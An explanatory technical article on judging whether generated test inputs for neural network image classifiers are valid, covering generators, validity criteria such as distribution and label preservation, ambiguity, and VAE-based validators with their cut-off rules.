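# Whether generated test inputs for neural networks are valid: density, uncertainty and human judgement as checks

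## How test inputs are generated, and why some are meaningless

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from examples that people have labelled. Developers usually hold back some of these examples as a test set and count how often the network's answer matches the label. Test input generators are programs that add to this set by altering real inputs or creating new ones. They usually search for inputs that the trained network misclassifies.

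Researchers in software engineering have built dozens of these tools since 2017. Some of the inputs they generate are useless for testing, such as an unreadable smear, a "5" that has turned into a "6", or a picture unlike anything in the training data. Inputs without such defects are called "valid", though the word has several meanings. A network's error on an input counts as a fault of the network only if the input is valid.

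### Tests without answers

Accuracy on a test set is easy to compute but can mislead. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, a study of how to configure one kind of generator, trace the problem to the quality of the test set. The test set should reflect the conditions the network will meet in use, but collecting and labelling such data takes a lot of time and money. The faults they look for appear in corner cases, which are rare inputs from sparse regions of the input space, so a sample of ordinary data contains few of them. A test set split off from the training data also has the same gaps, so if nobody photographed roads in fog, neither set will contain a foggy road.

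A generator can add fog to a picture, but the new picture has no label. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any source of the correct output for a given input, and a new input may not have one.

The problem is older than neural networks and arises even in a program that computes the sine function. For $x = 1.3$ the program returns 0.9636, and a tester without a table of sines cannot tell whether that is right. But the tester knows that $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin(x)$ for every $x$, so they run the program again on $\pi - 1.3$, about 1.8416. If the second result is 0.9511, the program has a bug, which the tester has found without knowing the sine of 1.3. A rule like this, which links a change in the input to a known effect on the correct output, is called a metamorphic relation. A failure beyond rounding error proves there is a bug, but passing the check proves little, since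 a program that always returns zero also passes.

For images the usual relation is that a small change leaves the label alone. Rotate a handwritten 7 by five degrees and it is still a 7, so if the network's answer changes, the network has erred on at least one of the two pictures. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, list brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain among the changes in use. Where the output is a number instead of a class, the relation needs a tolerance. DeepTest, a 2018 tool for self-driving systems, allows the error on an altered road image to reach λ times the mean squared error on the seed, and the tester chooses λ. (A seed is the real, labelled input from which a generated one derives.)

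Unlike the sine identity, which is a theorem, the rotation rule is an assumption that holds for small angles and most digits, and it fails without warning. If a 6 is rotated far enough to become a 9, the generator records a failure when the network correctly answers "9". Most generators rely on some version of this assumption, applying changes to a seed that are supposed to be small enough to let them keep its label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined five generators and noted that existing tools assume the label is still correct and do not consider whether the input is valid.

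Differential testing is another way to find errors without a label. The tester runs several networks on the same picture and looks for disagreement. When networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but this too assumes that the picture has a right answer.

### A classifier accepts anything of the right shape

Ordinary software can reject meaningless inputs that a neural network would accept. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a square-root function, which raises an exception when called with a negative number because the programmer wrote a precondition that the argument must meet. A network that classifies animals has no precondition beyond the dimensions of the pixel array, so it returns the name of an animal even when given a picture of a car. The last layer of a typical classifier, called softmax, turns the network's scores into shares that add up to one over the classes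 it was trained on. Those classes don't include "none of these", so an animal always gets the largest share.

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels per pixel can take $256^{784}$ forms, roughly $10^{1888}$, and nearly all of them look like meaningless static. Only a tiny fraction are readable digits, and the pixel values contain no marker that a generator could use to separate these from the rest.

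Five public image collections recur in the experiments:

- MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, each digit centred on a black background.
- FashionMNIST: pictures of clothing in ten classes, in the same size and format as MNIST.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): about 600,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, of digits cropped from photographs of house number plates, sometimes with parts of the neighbouring digits.
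- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, of animals and vehicles in ten classes.
- ImageNet: in these experiments the ImageNet-1K collection, about 1.4 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, "cat" and "pizza" among them.

Guo and colleagues found MNIST in 64 of their 89 papers and ImageNet in 25, so the evidence leans heavily on small grey digits.

### Four kinds of generator

The oldest tools change pixels directly. DeepXplore (2017) takes a seed and adds a patch of random pixels, a uniform change of brightness, or small altered squares. It uses gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the network's output, to find changes meant to cause an error (in the original version, a disagreement between several networks) and increase neuron coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, on at least one test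 input. Coverage comes from software testing, where tests that never execute a line of code cannot find a bug in it. DLFuzz (2018) adds faint noise to the seed, with the same two goals.

The analogy between neurons and lines of code now looks doubtful. One study that Guo and colleagues review found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the error rate on natural inputs, and another suggested that increasing coverage may make the images less natural.

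Pixel-changing tools mainly produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make the network err. Such images might well come from an attacker but hardly ever from a working camera, so Riccio and Tonella consider these tools more relevant to security testing than to testing for ordinary use. The changes can also be quite visible. Every real MNIST image has a black background, and both tools often left marks in it, so the digit stayed legible but the whole image resembled nothing in the dataset. The outputs also stay close to the seeds, which leaves large regions of legitimate inputs untested.

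SINVAD avoids most images that look like static by searching in the compressed space of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE consists of two networks trained together: an encoder that compresses an image to a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, and a decoder that rebuilds an image from it. A decoder trained on digits tends to turn nearby latent vectors into digit-like images. SINVAD adds a random number to one element of the vector, decodes the result, and checks whether the classifier has moved closer to an error. For larger photographs, Riccio and Tonella replaced the VAE with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network is trained to generate images that a second network misclassifies as real.

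The typical fault here is an image that looks realistic but shows the wrong thing. When the expected label on SVHN was "5", SINVAD produced convincing house numbers, but the human assessors read one of them as a 1. On ImageNet, some of its images were patchworks of plausible textures that didn't form an object.

DeepJanus changes a structured description of the input. It converts a handwritten digit to Scalable Vector Graphics, a format that stores a drawing as curves with control points, moves the points, and draws the result back into pixels, so the altered digit is still made of strokes. The method needs such a description, and Riccio and Tonella found no good one for complex photographs, so they left DeepJanus out of their ImageNet experiments. When they applied the digit format to SVHN, they got black-and-white outlines that looked nothing like the SVHN photographs, though people could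 often still read a house number in them.

Diffusion models are the most recent basis for generators. During training, noise gradually swamps an image, and the model learns to reverse the process step by step. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built what they describe as the first test generator for image classifiers around Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that also takes a text prompt, here one naming the class. They compared it with VAEs and GANs under an identical search, which is simple enough to write down. From a seed vector $z$ whose image the classifier gets right, the search makes 25 variants

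$$z' = z + \delta\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random normal noise and $\delta$ is the step size. It turns each variant into an image $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x),$$

the softmax share of the expected class minus the largest share of any other class. The variants with the lowest values survive, recombine and mutate. If the best value stops improving, $\delta$ doubles. A negative value means that the classifier now prefers another class, and the search ends there, or after 250 rounds without success.

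No term in $f$ depends on what the image shows, so turning a teddy bear into another object lowers $f$ just as well as finding a real weakness does. Human assessors judged that roughly half of the recognisable images Stable Diffusion made from teddy-bear seeds no longer showed a teddy bear. The text prompt counteracts this drift. A parameter called the guidance scale sets how closely the image follows the prompt, and following it more closely reduces variety. Maryam and colleagues set the scale to 3.5 for making seeds and 1.4 during the search. On the usual reading of the parameter, the lower value ties the image less closely to its class during the search, when the label is most likely to become wrong.

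Newer work tries to control diffusion models more precisely. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) argues that changing prompts or noise gives testers limited control. Its method fits an auxiliary network separately for each test case, working backwards from the failure the tester wants. It reports 20–100% more relevant failures than earlier generative tools at comparable running time, though that figure depends on what counts as relevant.

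### What a meaningless input costs

Most obviously, a tester learns nothing about a network's defects from an image the network could never receive in use, and the search has spent computing time finding it. That time adds up with diffusion models. Maryam and colleagues measured about 0.96 seconds to generate one MNIST digit with a diffusion model, compared with 0.27 milliseconds with a VAE.

Someone then has to look at the image behind each failure to tell whether the network or the generator made the mistake, because the log entry is the same in both cases (expected 5, predicted 6). Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing platform to judge 1,080 generated images, with two people for each image.

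Quality figures are misleading unless someone separates the valid inputs from the invalid ones. Testers want to count true failures, which are wrong outputs on recognisable inputs whose expected label is correct. Maryam and colleagues ran their diffusion-based generator on SVHN with a small initial step size and then with one ten times larger. The larger step raised the number of misclassified images from 66 to 95, but the number of those that both assessors could read and that still showed the seed's digit fell from 15 to 4. A tester comparing the two settings by misclassifications alone would have picked the worse one. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised confirmed failures from 29 to 37, so the larger step is not always worse, but a tester cannot tell from the raw count which case applies.

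Invalid inputs can also distort other measures. Riccio and Tonella, whose automated checks rejected about 16% of the generated images, cite earlier work by Swaroopa Dola and colleagues in which invalid inputs influenced neuron coverage, so such inputs can make a test set look more thorough than it is. They could also affect the results of retraining. Vekariya and colleagues retrained networks on generated images and report a mean accuracy gain of about 77 percentage points on held-out generated images, with almost no loss on the original test sets. But if some of the transformations had destroyed the content of a picture, the seed's label would still be used as the correct answer in both retraining and measurement, and part of the gain would come from learning wrong answers.

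### How studies check their inputs

In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 26 studies assess the validity of generated inputs. Eighteen do so automatically and 18 by hand, with ten doing both. Another 16 studies report how many inputs, or how many failing inputs, their generator produced but are not among the 26, out of 36 that report such counts. The figure of 16 somewhat overstates how many studies neglect validity, because a tool may have a safeguard built in. CAGFuzz, one of the 16, keeps a new image only if it stays similar enough to its seed.

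Manual checking can provide little evidence that generated inputs are valid. Many papers print a selection of generated images to show that they look natural, but the selected images may not represent the rest. Reporting the number or share of inputs that people accepted is more informative.

Many of the automated checks measure how much a generated image differs from its seed. Some studies average the difference in pixel values. Others use the Structural Similarity Index, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, to convert the seed and the generated image to vectors, and measures "semantic drift" as the cosine distance between them.

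Distance from the seed input is a weak proxy for validity, especially when it is measured in changed pixels. A short stroke across the open top of a 4 turns it into a 9 by changing only a few pixels, while fog can change nearly every pixel in a road image without altering the road's position. Vekariya and colleagues dropped strict pixel limits because they tend to exclude changes like fog and motion blur. That is reasonable for testing a driving system, but it removes one safeguard against fog so thick that the road is no longer visible. Distance between DINOv2 vectors should cope better with weather because it compares learned features instead of raw pixels, but a small distance still does not establish that the original label is correct for the changed image.

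## What it means for a test input to be valid

Whether distance from the seed is a good check on validity depends on what "valid" means. Researchers use the word for at least four properties, and a generated picture can have some of them without the others. Two studies of the same pictures can therefore report very different shares of valid ones without either being wrong.

### Four criteria

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert in the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Such an input is recognisable. The car shown to an animal classifier fails this criterion, even if the photograph is sharp. The only direct way to measure recognisability is to ask people.

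Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, start from ordinary software instead. A specification $\mathcal{S}$ gives every possible input either a correct output or an error value $e$. Inputs that should produce $e$ are invalid, and the rest form a set $V$. A typical classifier has no output that corresponds to $e$, and often nobody has written its specification, so Dola and colleagues take $V$ from the data. It consists of the inputs that belong to the distribution behind the training examples. They expect a trained network $\mathcal{N}$ to satisfy

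$$\Pr(\mathcal{N}(i) = \mathcal{S}(i) \mid i \in V) \geq 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that the developer will tolerate. A valid input, on this view, is in-distribution: it could plausibly have come from the distribution that produced the training data. All other inputs are out-of-distribution.

Nobody can look up whether an input belongs to $V$, because developers only have a finite sample from it. Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, concedes that there is no perfect ground truth for this. In practice, a program scores the input and someone chooses a cut-off, so the result is always an estimate.

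A generated input is label-preserving if it has the same correct label as its seed. For image classifiers, people have to supply the correct label, so Riccio and Tonella measured label preservation only among pictures that their assessors had recognised. In driving, an input can keep its correct label even when people can't work it out from the picture. For example, fog that hides the road doesn't change the correct steering angle.

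An input is realistic if a camera, scanner or other sensor could have recorded it where the network will be used, so the same picture can be realistic for one system and impossible for another. Riccio and Tonella distinguish realism from their own criterion with the example of a digitally altered dog that people still recognise as an animal but that looks nothing like a real photograph.

### One handwritten 5, altered six ways

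Riccio and Tonella gave their generators a 5 as the seed in both digit experiments, and a 5 also serves well to separate the criteria. Suppose that a bank trains a network on MNIST and uses it to read forms that customers fill in with dark ink on light paper. A scanner records each digit, and a program inverts the brightness, so the network receives a light stroke on a dark background, as in MNIST. Applying the definitions to six altered versions of a clean 5 gives these verdicts:

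| Altered version | Recognisable | In-distribution | Label-preserving | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise over the whole picture | Yes | No, on a strict reading | Yes | Yes, scanners add grain |
| Grey background | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, some paper is grey |
| Morph into a clean 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Morph halfway to a 6 | No, two labels fit | Borderline | Undecided | Yes, people write such digits |
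| Colour inversion | Yes | No | Yes | No, the program prevents it |
| Random texture | No | No | No | No |

The noisy 5 and the grey 5 are out-of-distribution because MNIST backgrounds are always black. How strictly to apply this criterion is a choice, and automated validators (programs that accept or reject generated inputs without asking a person) can disagree. Riccio and Tonella tried two on the same set of noisy MNIST digits, and one accepted 37% while the other accepted 85%. If an attacker had tuned the noise pixel by pixel to fool the network, the noisy 5 would also be unrealistic, because a scanner is very unlikely to produce that particular pattern.

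The clean 6 passes every check except label preservation, because its expected label is still "5". If someone relabels it as a 6, it becomes a valid test input, and a network that answers "5" has made a real error.

No property in the table implies all the others. The grey 5 is recognisable, label-preserving and realistic without being in-distribution, and the clean 6 is in-distribution without being label-preserving. Still, people can normally read a digit that has kept its label. In-distribution inputs also tend to be realistic, but only if the training data came from the place where the network will be used, and MNIST did not come from this bank.

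### The case for testing only inside the training distribution

Dola and colleagues want generators to produce in-distribution inputs only. Their case comes down to three steps:

1. Training prepares a network to generalise to the distribution its training data came from, and to nothing else.
2. A wrong output on an input from outside that distribution is therefore no defect of the learned function.
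3. Tests that cannot reveal a defect cost time and distort the results, so testers should drop them.

They give practical reasons for the last step. Developers who keep finding meaningless pictures among the failures may stop using the tool. Such pictures also inflate neuron coverage. In ordinary software, an invalid input mostly exercises the code that checks inputs and reports errors, so it adds little to the coverage of the main logic. A network has no such separation. In an experiment on LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons, 100 in-distribution inputs from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, 100 out-of-distribution inputs activated 35, and the two sets together activated 42.

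The premise about training is correct, since the inequality above guarantees nothing about inputs outside $V$, but it doesn't settle whether $V$ is the distribution that matters. Beschastnikh, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out that inputs in real deployments may deviate from the training distribution, and consider this a fundamental problem with using any finite dataset. For example, a self-driving car may encounter fog even if its training data contained none.

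Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *DistXplore*, base their objection on this gap. They count every input relevant to the task as valid, such as all images of digits, and treat the training data as a small sample that may not represent the whole. A digit written in an unusual style can then be both valid and out-of-distribution. They print several images of digits and clothing that look right to the eye, although the density model of Dola and colleagues, which scores how probable an input is under the training distribution, rejects them. The bank's grey 5 is a similar case.

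Their alternative, "relevant to the task", is no easier to compute than "in-distribution". In practice, Wang and colleagues accept a generated input $x'$ if it stays close to its seed $x$, with $\|x' - x\|_p < d$ for a chosen radius $d$. The $L_p$ norm measures the total size of the pixel changes, or the largest single change if $p$ is infinite. This criterion reintroduces the problem with measuring distance in pixels.

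A defender of the argument can answer that the dataset is at fault in these cases and that the network performed as well as anyone could expect. That seems to me the right way to assign blame, but a tester usually has to assess the whole system, not just the network.

A bank's customers do not care whether a misread amount comes from the network or from its training data. Safety-critical systems must also respond sensibly to inputs that the network cannot handle. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) describes a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If a patient has an implant and the training data contained hardly any implants, the network may mistake it for something relevant to the diagnosis. The system should detect that the image is out-of-distribution and refer it to a human expert, whose label can later be added to the training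 set. If the input is not an ultrasound image at all, the system should reject it and raise an alert. Out-of-distribution tests are needed to check whether the system does either of these things.

Dola and colleagues reach a similar point at the end of their paper. They sketch a "defensive" network, in which a detector returns an error for any out-of-distribution input and passes the rest to the classifier. Tests of the classifier would stay inside the distribution, but tests of the detector would have to cover a wider range of inputs. This limits their conclusion considerably, since the rejected tests are now useful for testing the detector. The random texture should clearly produce an error. The grey 5 is harder, because refusing it is safe but makes the system useless to a bank that prints its forms on grey paper.

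Security testing conflicts with the argument more directly. An attacker chooses the input, so it doesn't matter how rarely that input would occur by chance. Weiss and colleagues class adversarial images as out-of-distribution, so a perfect in-distribution filter would remove the attacks that a security tester wants to try. Wang and colleagues add that failures differ in how easily a defence can catch them, much as a parser catches malformed input before it reaches an ordinary program. One defence they tried detected almost all the errors from adversarial attacks and distribution-aware generators, but only 66% of those from DistXplore. Staying close to the training distribution evidently did not make an error hard to detect.

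The complaints about wasted time and inflated coverage still hold, but they apply much more to the random texture than to the grey 5. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville make a related criticism of research on out-of-distribution detection, which commonly treats any other dataset as out-of-distribution. They argue that the cases of practical interest are those that differ in meaning for a given context. Labelling both the texture and the grey 5 "out-of-distribution" hides the fact that the grey 5 is still a 5, while the texture is not a digit at all.

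### Knowing which side an input is on

A tester can also keep both kinds of input and record which kind each one is. In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) note that a generator may find an error because the model is of poor quality, or because the input is an outlier that the model lacked the training data to handle. The two problems need different repairs. They studied the effect of this distinction in 451 experimental configurations with 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. Taking the distribution into account in both testing and retraining outperformed retraining that ignored it by up to 21.5%.

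Berend's short paper of the following year shows how such a scheme works. The generator applies one of eight common changes, such as a shift of position or colour, to a seed from the training set. A detector then gives the result an out-of-distribution score. Berend set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of scores for in-distribution data, so about one ordinary input in a hundred is wrongly classed as out-of-distribution.

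On CIFAR-10, a generator guided by neuron coverage found 24,646 errors, of which 10,983 counted as in-distribution. The other 55% were out-of-distribution and might have been irrelevant to the task. A finer coverage measure divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts the sections reached. When this measure guided the generator, under 10% of the errors were out-of-distribution. The measure that guides the search therefore strongly affects how many failures a tester would discard.

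Berend then added 10,000 errors to the original training set and retrained the network. Adding in-distribution errors made it 10.05% more accurate than adding errors chosen at random, and adding only out-of-distribution errors lowered accuracy by 54.62% on average. Berend measured accuracy on a separate set of 2,000 generated errors. The paper does not give the proportion of these that were in-distribution, and if most were, training on in-distribution errors had an obvious advantage.

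Out-of-distribution data need not harm a network, and training on test failures can even improve its accuracy on such data. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao (2023) further trained a large ImageNet classifier on failures that people had found with a tool called AdaVision. Its accuracy on the classes concerned rose from 78.0% to 84.0% across five out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet, with no loss of overall accuracy on ImageNet itself. Gao's and Berend's experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. Still, Gao's result makes it hard to believe that a network can improve only on its original distribution, and Berend's is a reason to inspect generated errors before adding them to the training data.

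### Inputs with no single right label

The 5 that is halfway to a 6 causes a different difficulty. The usual test compares the network's answer with the correct label, and here two labels are partly correct. Weiss and colleagues write $P(c \mid x)$ for the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $c$, and they define $x$ as truly ambiguous if

$$P(c \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{for more than one class } c.$$

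The task defines this probability, independently of any network. For the digit halfway between a 5 and a 6, $P(5 \mid x)$ and $P(6 \mid x)$ might both be 0.5. Weiss and colleagues call an input invalid when every class has probability zero, as with the random texture.

Taken literally, the definition is very broad, since a cautious reader might give even a neat 5 a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a 6. Weiss and colleagues used a stricter rule for their test set, keeping a generated image only if its two class probabilities, as estimated by a trained network, differed by at most 0.25, so neither could exceed 0.625. They looked through 300 of the MNIST images themselves and found few bad ones, but left a proper experiment with human assessors to future work.

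To make the images, they trained a separate autoencoder (a relative of the VAE) for each pair of classes and decoded points between the two. Using only two classes at a time matters because, in a latent space that holds all ten digits, the line from the 0s to the 7s may pass through the 4s, and its midpoint would then be a clear 4.

Ambiguous inputs are easy to confuse with inputs on which a network is uncertain. A network's decision frontier is the boundary where its predicted class changes, and several generators search for inputs near it. A badly trained network's frontier may run through a group of clear 5s. Those pictures are unambiguous, so the network's errors on them are real. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 of MNIST's 10,000 test images on which a classifier's softmax outputs were most evenly spread, and considered only 18 possibly ambiguous. The rest included unreadable pictures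 and ordinary digits that the network had difficulty classifying.

Counting errors on ambiguous inputs is misleading, because even a perfect classifier will often be wrong. If $P(5 \mid x) = 0.6$, the best it can do is answer "5" and be right 60% of the time. Networks trained on similar ambiguous images gave the more probable label for only 53% of the ambiguous MNIST test images, but that label was among their top two answers for 98%, so few of their errors came from failing to recognize the image.

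Riccio and Tonella's definition excludes inputs that nobody can label confidently, but their survey used a looser rule. Assessors chose one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit", and a picture counted as valid if both assessors chose some digit. A picture that one assessor called a 5 and the other a 6 would therefore have counted as valid.

Whether to discard ambiguous inputs depends on what the system should do with them. In the ultrasound example, a familiar kind of image may still contain too little information to decide whether the patient has cancer. A probability is then the right output, and it can help the patient decide about further tests. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the input itself and more training data cannot remove it. The patient with the implant illustrates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and could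 be reduced with more data. A system may need separate checks for the two kinds of uncertainty, since methods that detect ambiguous inputs well tend to do worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Choosing a criterion for the purpose

A bank that wants to know what will go wrong in daily use needs realistic, recognisable inputs with correct expected labels. It should keep the noisy 5 and the grey 5, relabel the clean 6, and discard the inverted 5. Even then, the share of failures among generated inputs can't be used to estimate the error rate in use, because the generator searched for inputs that cause failures.

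In-distribution inputs suit the narrower question of whether the network has learned what it could from its training data. A developer comparing two network designs trained on the same data may want to answer this question, and can reasonably exclude the grey 5. Someone deciding which data to collect next should instead look for recognisable, realistic inputs that are out of distribution, since these reveal gaps in the training set.

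Label preservation matters most in security testing, because an attack on the form reader succeeds when a person still sees a 5 but the network reads something else. The picture has to be realistic only to the extent that an attacker could get it into the system, by altering a paper form or tampering with the file after the scan.

Testing a detector that should reject invalid inputs requires inputs that other testers discard, such as the random texture. It also requires enough ordinary digits to show that the detector does not reject them too. If the system should also report doubt, the image halfway between two digits is a good test, provided that the expected output is a pair of probabilities and not a single label.

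## Checking inputs against a learned model of the training data

A program can estimate whether an input is in-distribution from the training data alone. The usual method is to train a second network on the same images as the network under test and check how well the second network can rebuild a new input. Research on test generators relies mainly on two validators of this kind, both of which use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Dola and colleagues built one, which later papers call DAIV (distribution-aware input validation). The other, SelfOracle, comes from research on self-driving cars.

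### How a VAE rebuilds an image

Like a VAE, an ordinary autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, and the latent vector between them is also called the code. Training reduces the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as digits consisting of a few strokes on a black background. An image without these regularities should be reconstructed poorly. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) demonstrates this with an autoencoder trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. Among 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe, the shoe had the largest error, 0.062.

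A VAE replaces the fixed code and the fixed reconstruction with probability distributions:

1. The encoder converts the image $x$ into a mean $\mu_z$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_z$ for each element of the code. Together they define a normal distribution $q_\phi(z \mid x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights.
2. The program draws a code from this distribution by computing $z = \mu_z + \sigma_z\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise.
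3. The decoder, with weights $\theta$, converts $z$ into a distribution over images, $p_\theta(x \mid z)$. In the version that DAIV uses, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel.

Training adjusts both sets of weights to maximise the following quantity, summed over the training images:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

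The first term is high when the decoder, given a code drawn for $x$, assigns a high density to the original pixels. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of codes for this image lies from a common reference distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard normal. For one element of the code, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. This is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and 4.5 when $\mu = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$. The penalty keeps the codes of different images close together, so points between them also tend to decode to something that looks like a digit. The full expression is a lower bound on $\log p_\theta(x)$, the log density that the model assigns to the image, which takes too much computation to find exactly.

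### Reconstruction probability as a score

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, turned the first term into a score for new inputs. They encode the input, draw $L$ codes, decode each one, and average how well the results account for the original:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x \mid z^{(l)}), \qquad z^{(l)} \sim q_\phi(z \mid x).$$

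A low score marks an anomaly. Unlike reconstruction error, this score accounts for how much each pixel normally varies. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training image, so the decoder predicts a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. At the edge of a stroke, it predicts a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If a test image is 0.1 brighter than predicted at both pixels, the squared error is 0.01 for each. But the corner pixel is ten standard deviations from its mean and lowers the log density by 50, while the edge pixel is 0.4 standard deviations away and lowers it by only 0.08. A faint grey background can therefore lower a digit's score more than a badly drawn stroke.

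For continuous pixel values, the "reconstruction probability" is computed from densities, which can exceed one (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 peaks at about 40). An and Cho argue that probabilities make cut-offs easier to choose because 1% means the same for any data, but this does not hold for densities, so a tester still has to find a cut-off from data. The score also leaves out the second term of $\mathcal{L}$, so an image with a very unusual code is not penalised as long as the decoder rebuilds it well.

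An and Cho's experiment shows how this check can fail. They removed one digit class from MNIST, trained a VAE on the other nine, and scored both familiar and removed digits for how anomalous they were. They repeated this for all ten classes. One of their measures was AUC, the share of pairs of one removed and one familiar digit in which the removed digit gets the more anomalous score. Guessing would give 0.5. The VAE reached 0.92 for 0s and for 2s, but only 0.60 for 7s, 0.55 for 9s and 0.136 for 1s. In about 86% of the pairs, a removed 1 was scored as more normal than a familiar digit. An and Cho attribute this to the shape of a 1, a single vertical stroke, which the VAE had learned to draw from digits like 4, 7 and 9.

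Good reconstruction shows only that the decoder can assemble an image from parts it has learned. Bouman and Heskes warn against the general assumption that anomalies are harder to rebuild than normal data in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025). *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) summarises their result as showing that autoencoders can accurately rebuild anomalies between groups of normal data or beyond them. A 5 that is halfway to a 6 lies between two groups, so a VAE may well rebuild it accurately.

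This also makes a VAE less useful for checking generators that use one themselves. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* searches the codes of a VAE variant to stay close to the training data, and SINVAD also decodes its digits from a VAE. When Riccio and Tonella ran two validators on SINVAD's MNIST images, DAIV accepted 97% and SelfOracle accepted 100%. These figures are weak evidence that the images are valid, because the generator and both validators rely on the same kind of model.

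### Two ways to set the cut-off

A score becomes a validator only once someone chooses a cut-off. Dola and colleagues choose theirs with the help of an anomaly set, a second collection of images with the same dimensions but unrelated content. For MNIST they use the clothing in FashionMNIST, and for SVHN the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. They score both collections, try a range of cut-offs, and keep the one with the highest F-measure,

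$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of rejected images that really come from the anomaly set, and the recall $R$ is the share of the anomaly set that the cut-off rejects.

For example, five digits might score 90, 85, 80, 75 and 50, and five garments 55, 30, 20, 15 and 10. The validator rejects every input that scores below the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Garments rejected | Digits rejected | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
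|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 52 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The rule gives a cut-off of 60. A cut-off of 70 would have the same F-measure, because no digit or garment scores between 60 and 70. But if a generator produces an altered 5 with a score of 65, the validator accepts it at 60 and rejects it at 70, and the two collections give no reason to prefer either cut-off. The cut-off also depends on which garments are used. If the garment scoring 55 is replaced with one scoring 25, a cut-off of 40 separates the collections perfectly, and the altered 5 passes easily.

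SelfOracle needs no anomaly set. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, start from the mean squared reconstruction error $r$ of each training image. They treat the errors at individual pixels as roughly normal with different variances, in which case the average of their squares approximately follows a Gamma distribution. This is a skewed distribution over positive numbers with the density

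$$f(r) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, r^{\alpha - 1} e^{-\beta r},$$

where $\Gamma(\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the total probability one. They fit the shape $\alpha$ and the rate $\beta$ to the errors by maximum likelihood. The tester then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate $\epsilon$, which is the share of ordinary images that the validator may wrongly reject, and the cut-off is the error that the fitted distribution exceeds with probability $\epsilon$.

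On one set of driving images, Stocco and Calzana estimated $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$, which gives a mean error of $15/392$, or about 0.038. The cut-off is about 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and about 0.065 for a rate of 1%. An image with an error of 0.06 would therefore fail the check at the 5% rate but pass at the 1% rate.

With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the VAE version of SelfOracle raised false alarms in 4.6% of three-second windows of simulated driving under familiar conditions. With a target of 1%, the rate was 0.2%, a worse match. The alarms were based on errors averaged over several successive frames, so these rates don't directly show how often a single image would be wrongly rejected.

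SelfOracle's rule is calculated without invalid inputs, so the tester knows roughly how many valid inputs it will reject but not how many invalid ones it will accept. A random texture, for example, passes if the VAE happens to reconstruct it well. The F-measure rule does use invalid inputs, but only those in the anomaly set. These may be images of clothing when the valid inputs are digits, and test generators rarely change a digit that much.

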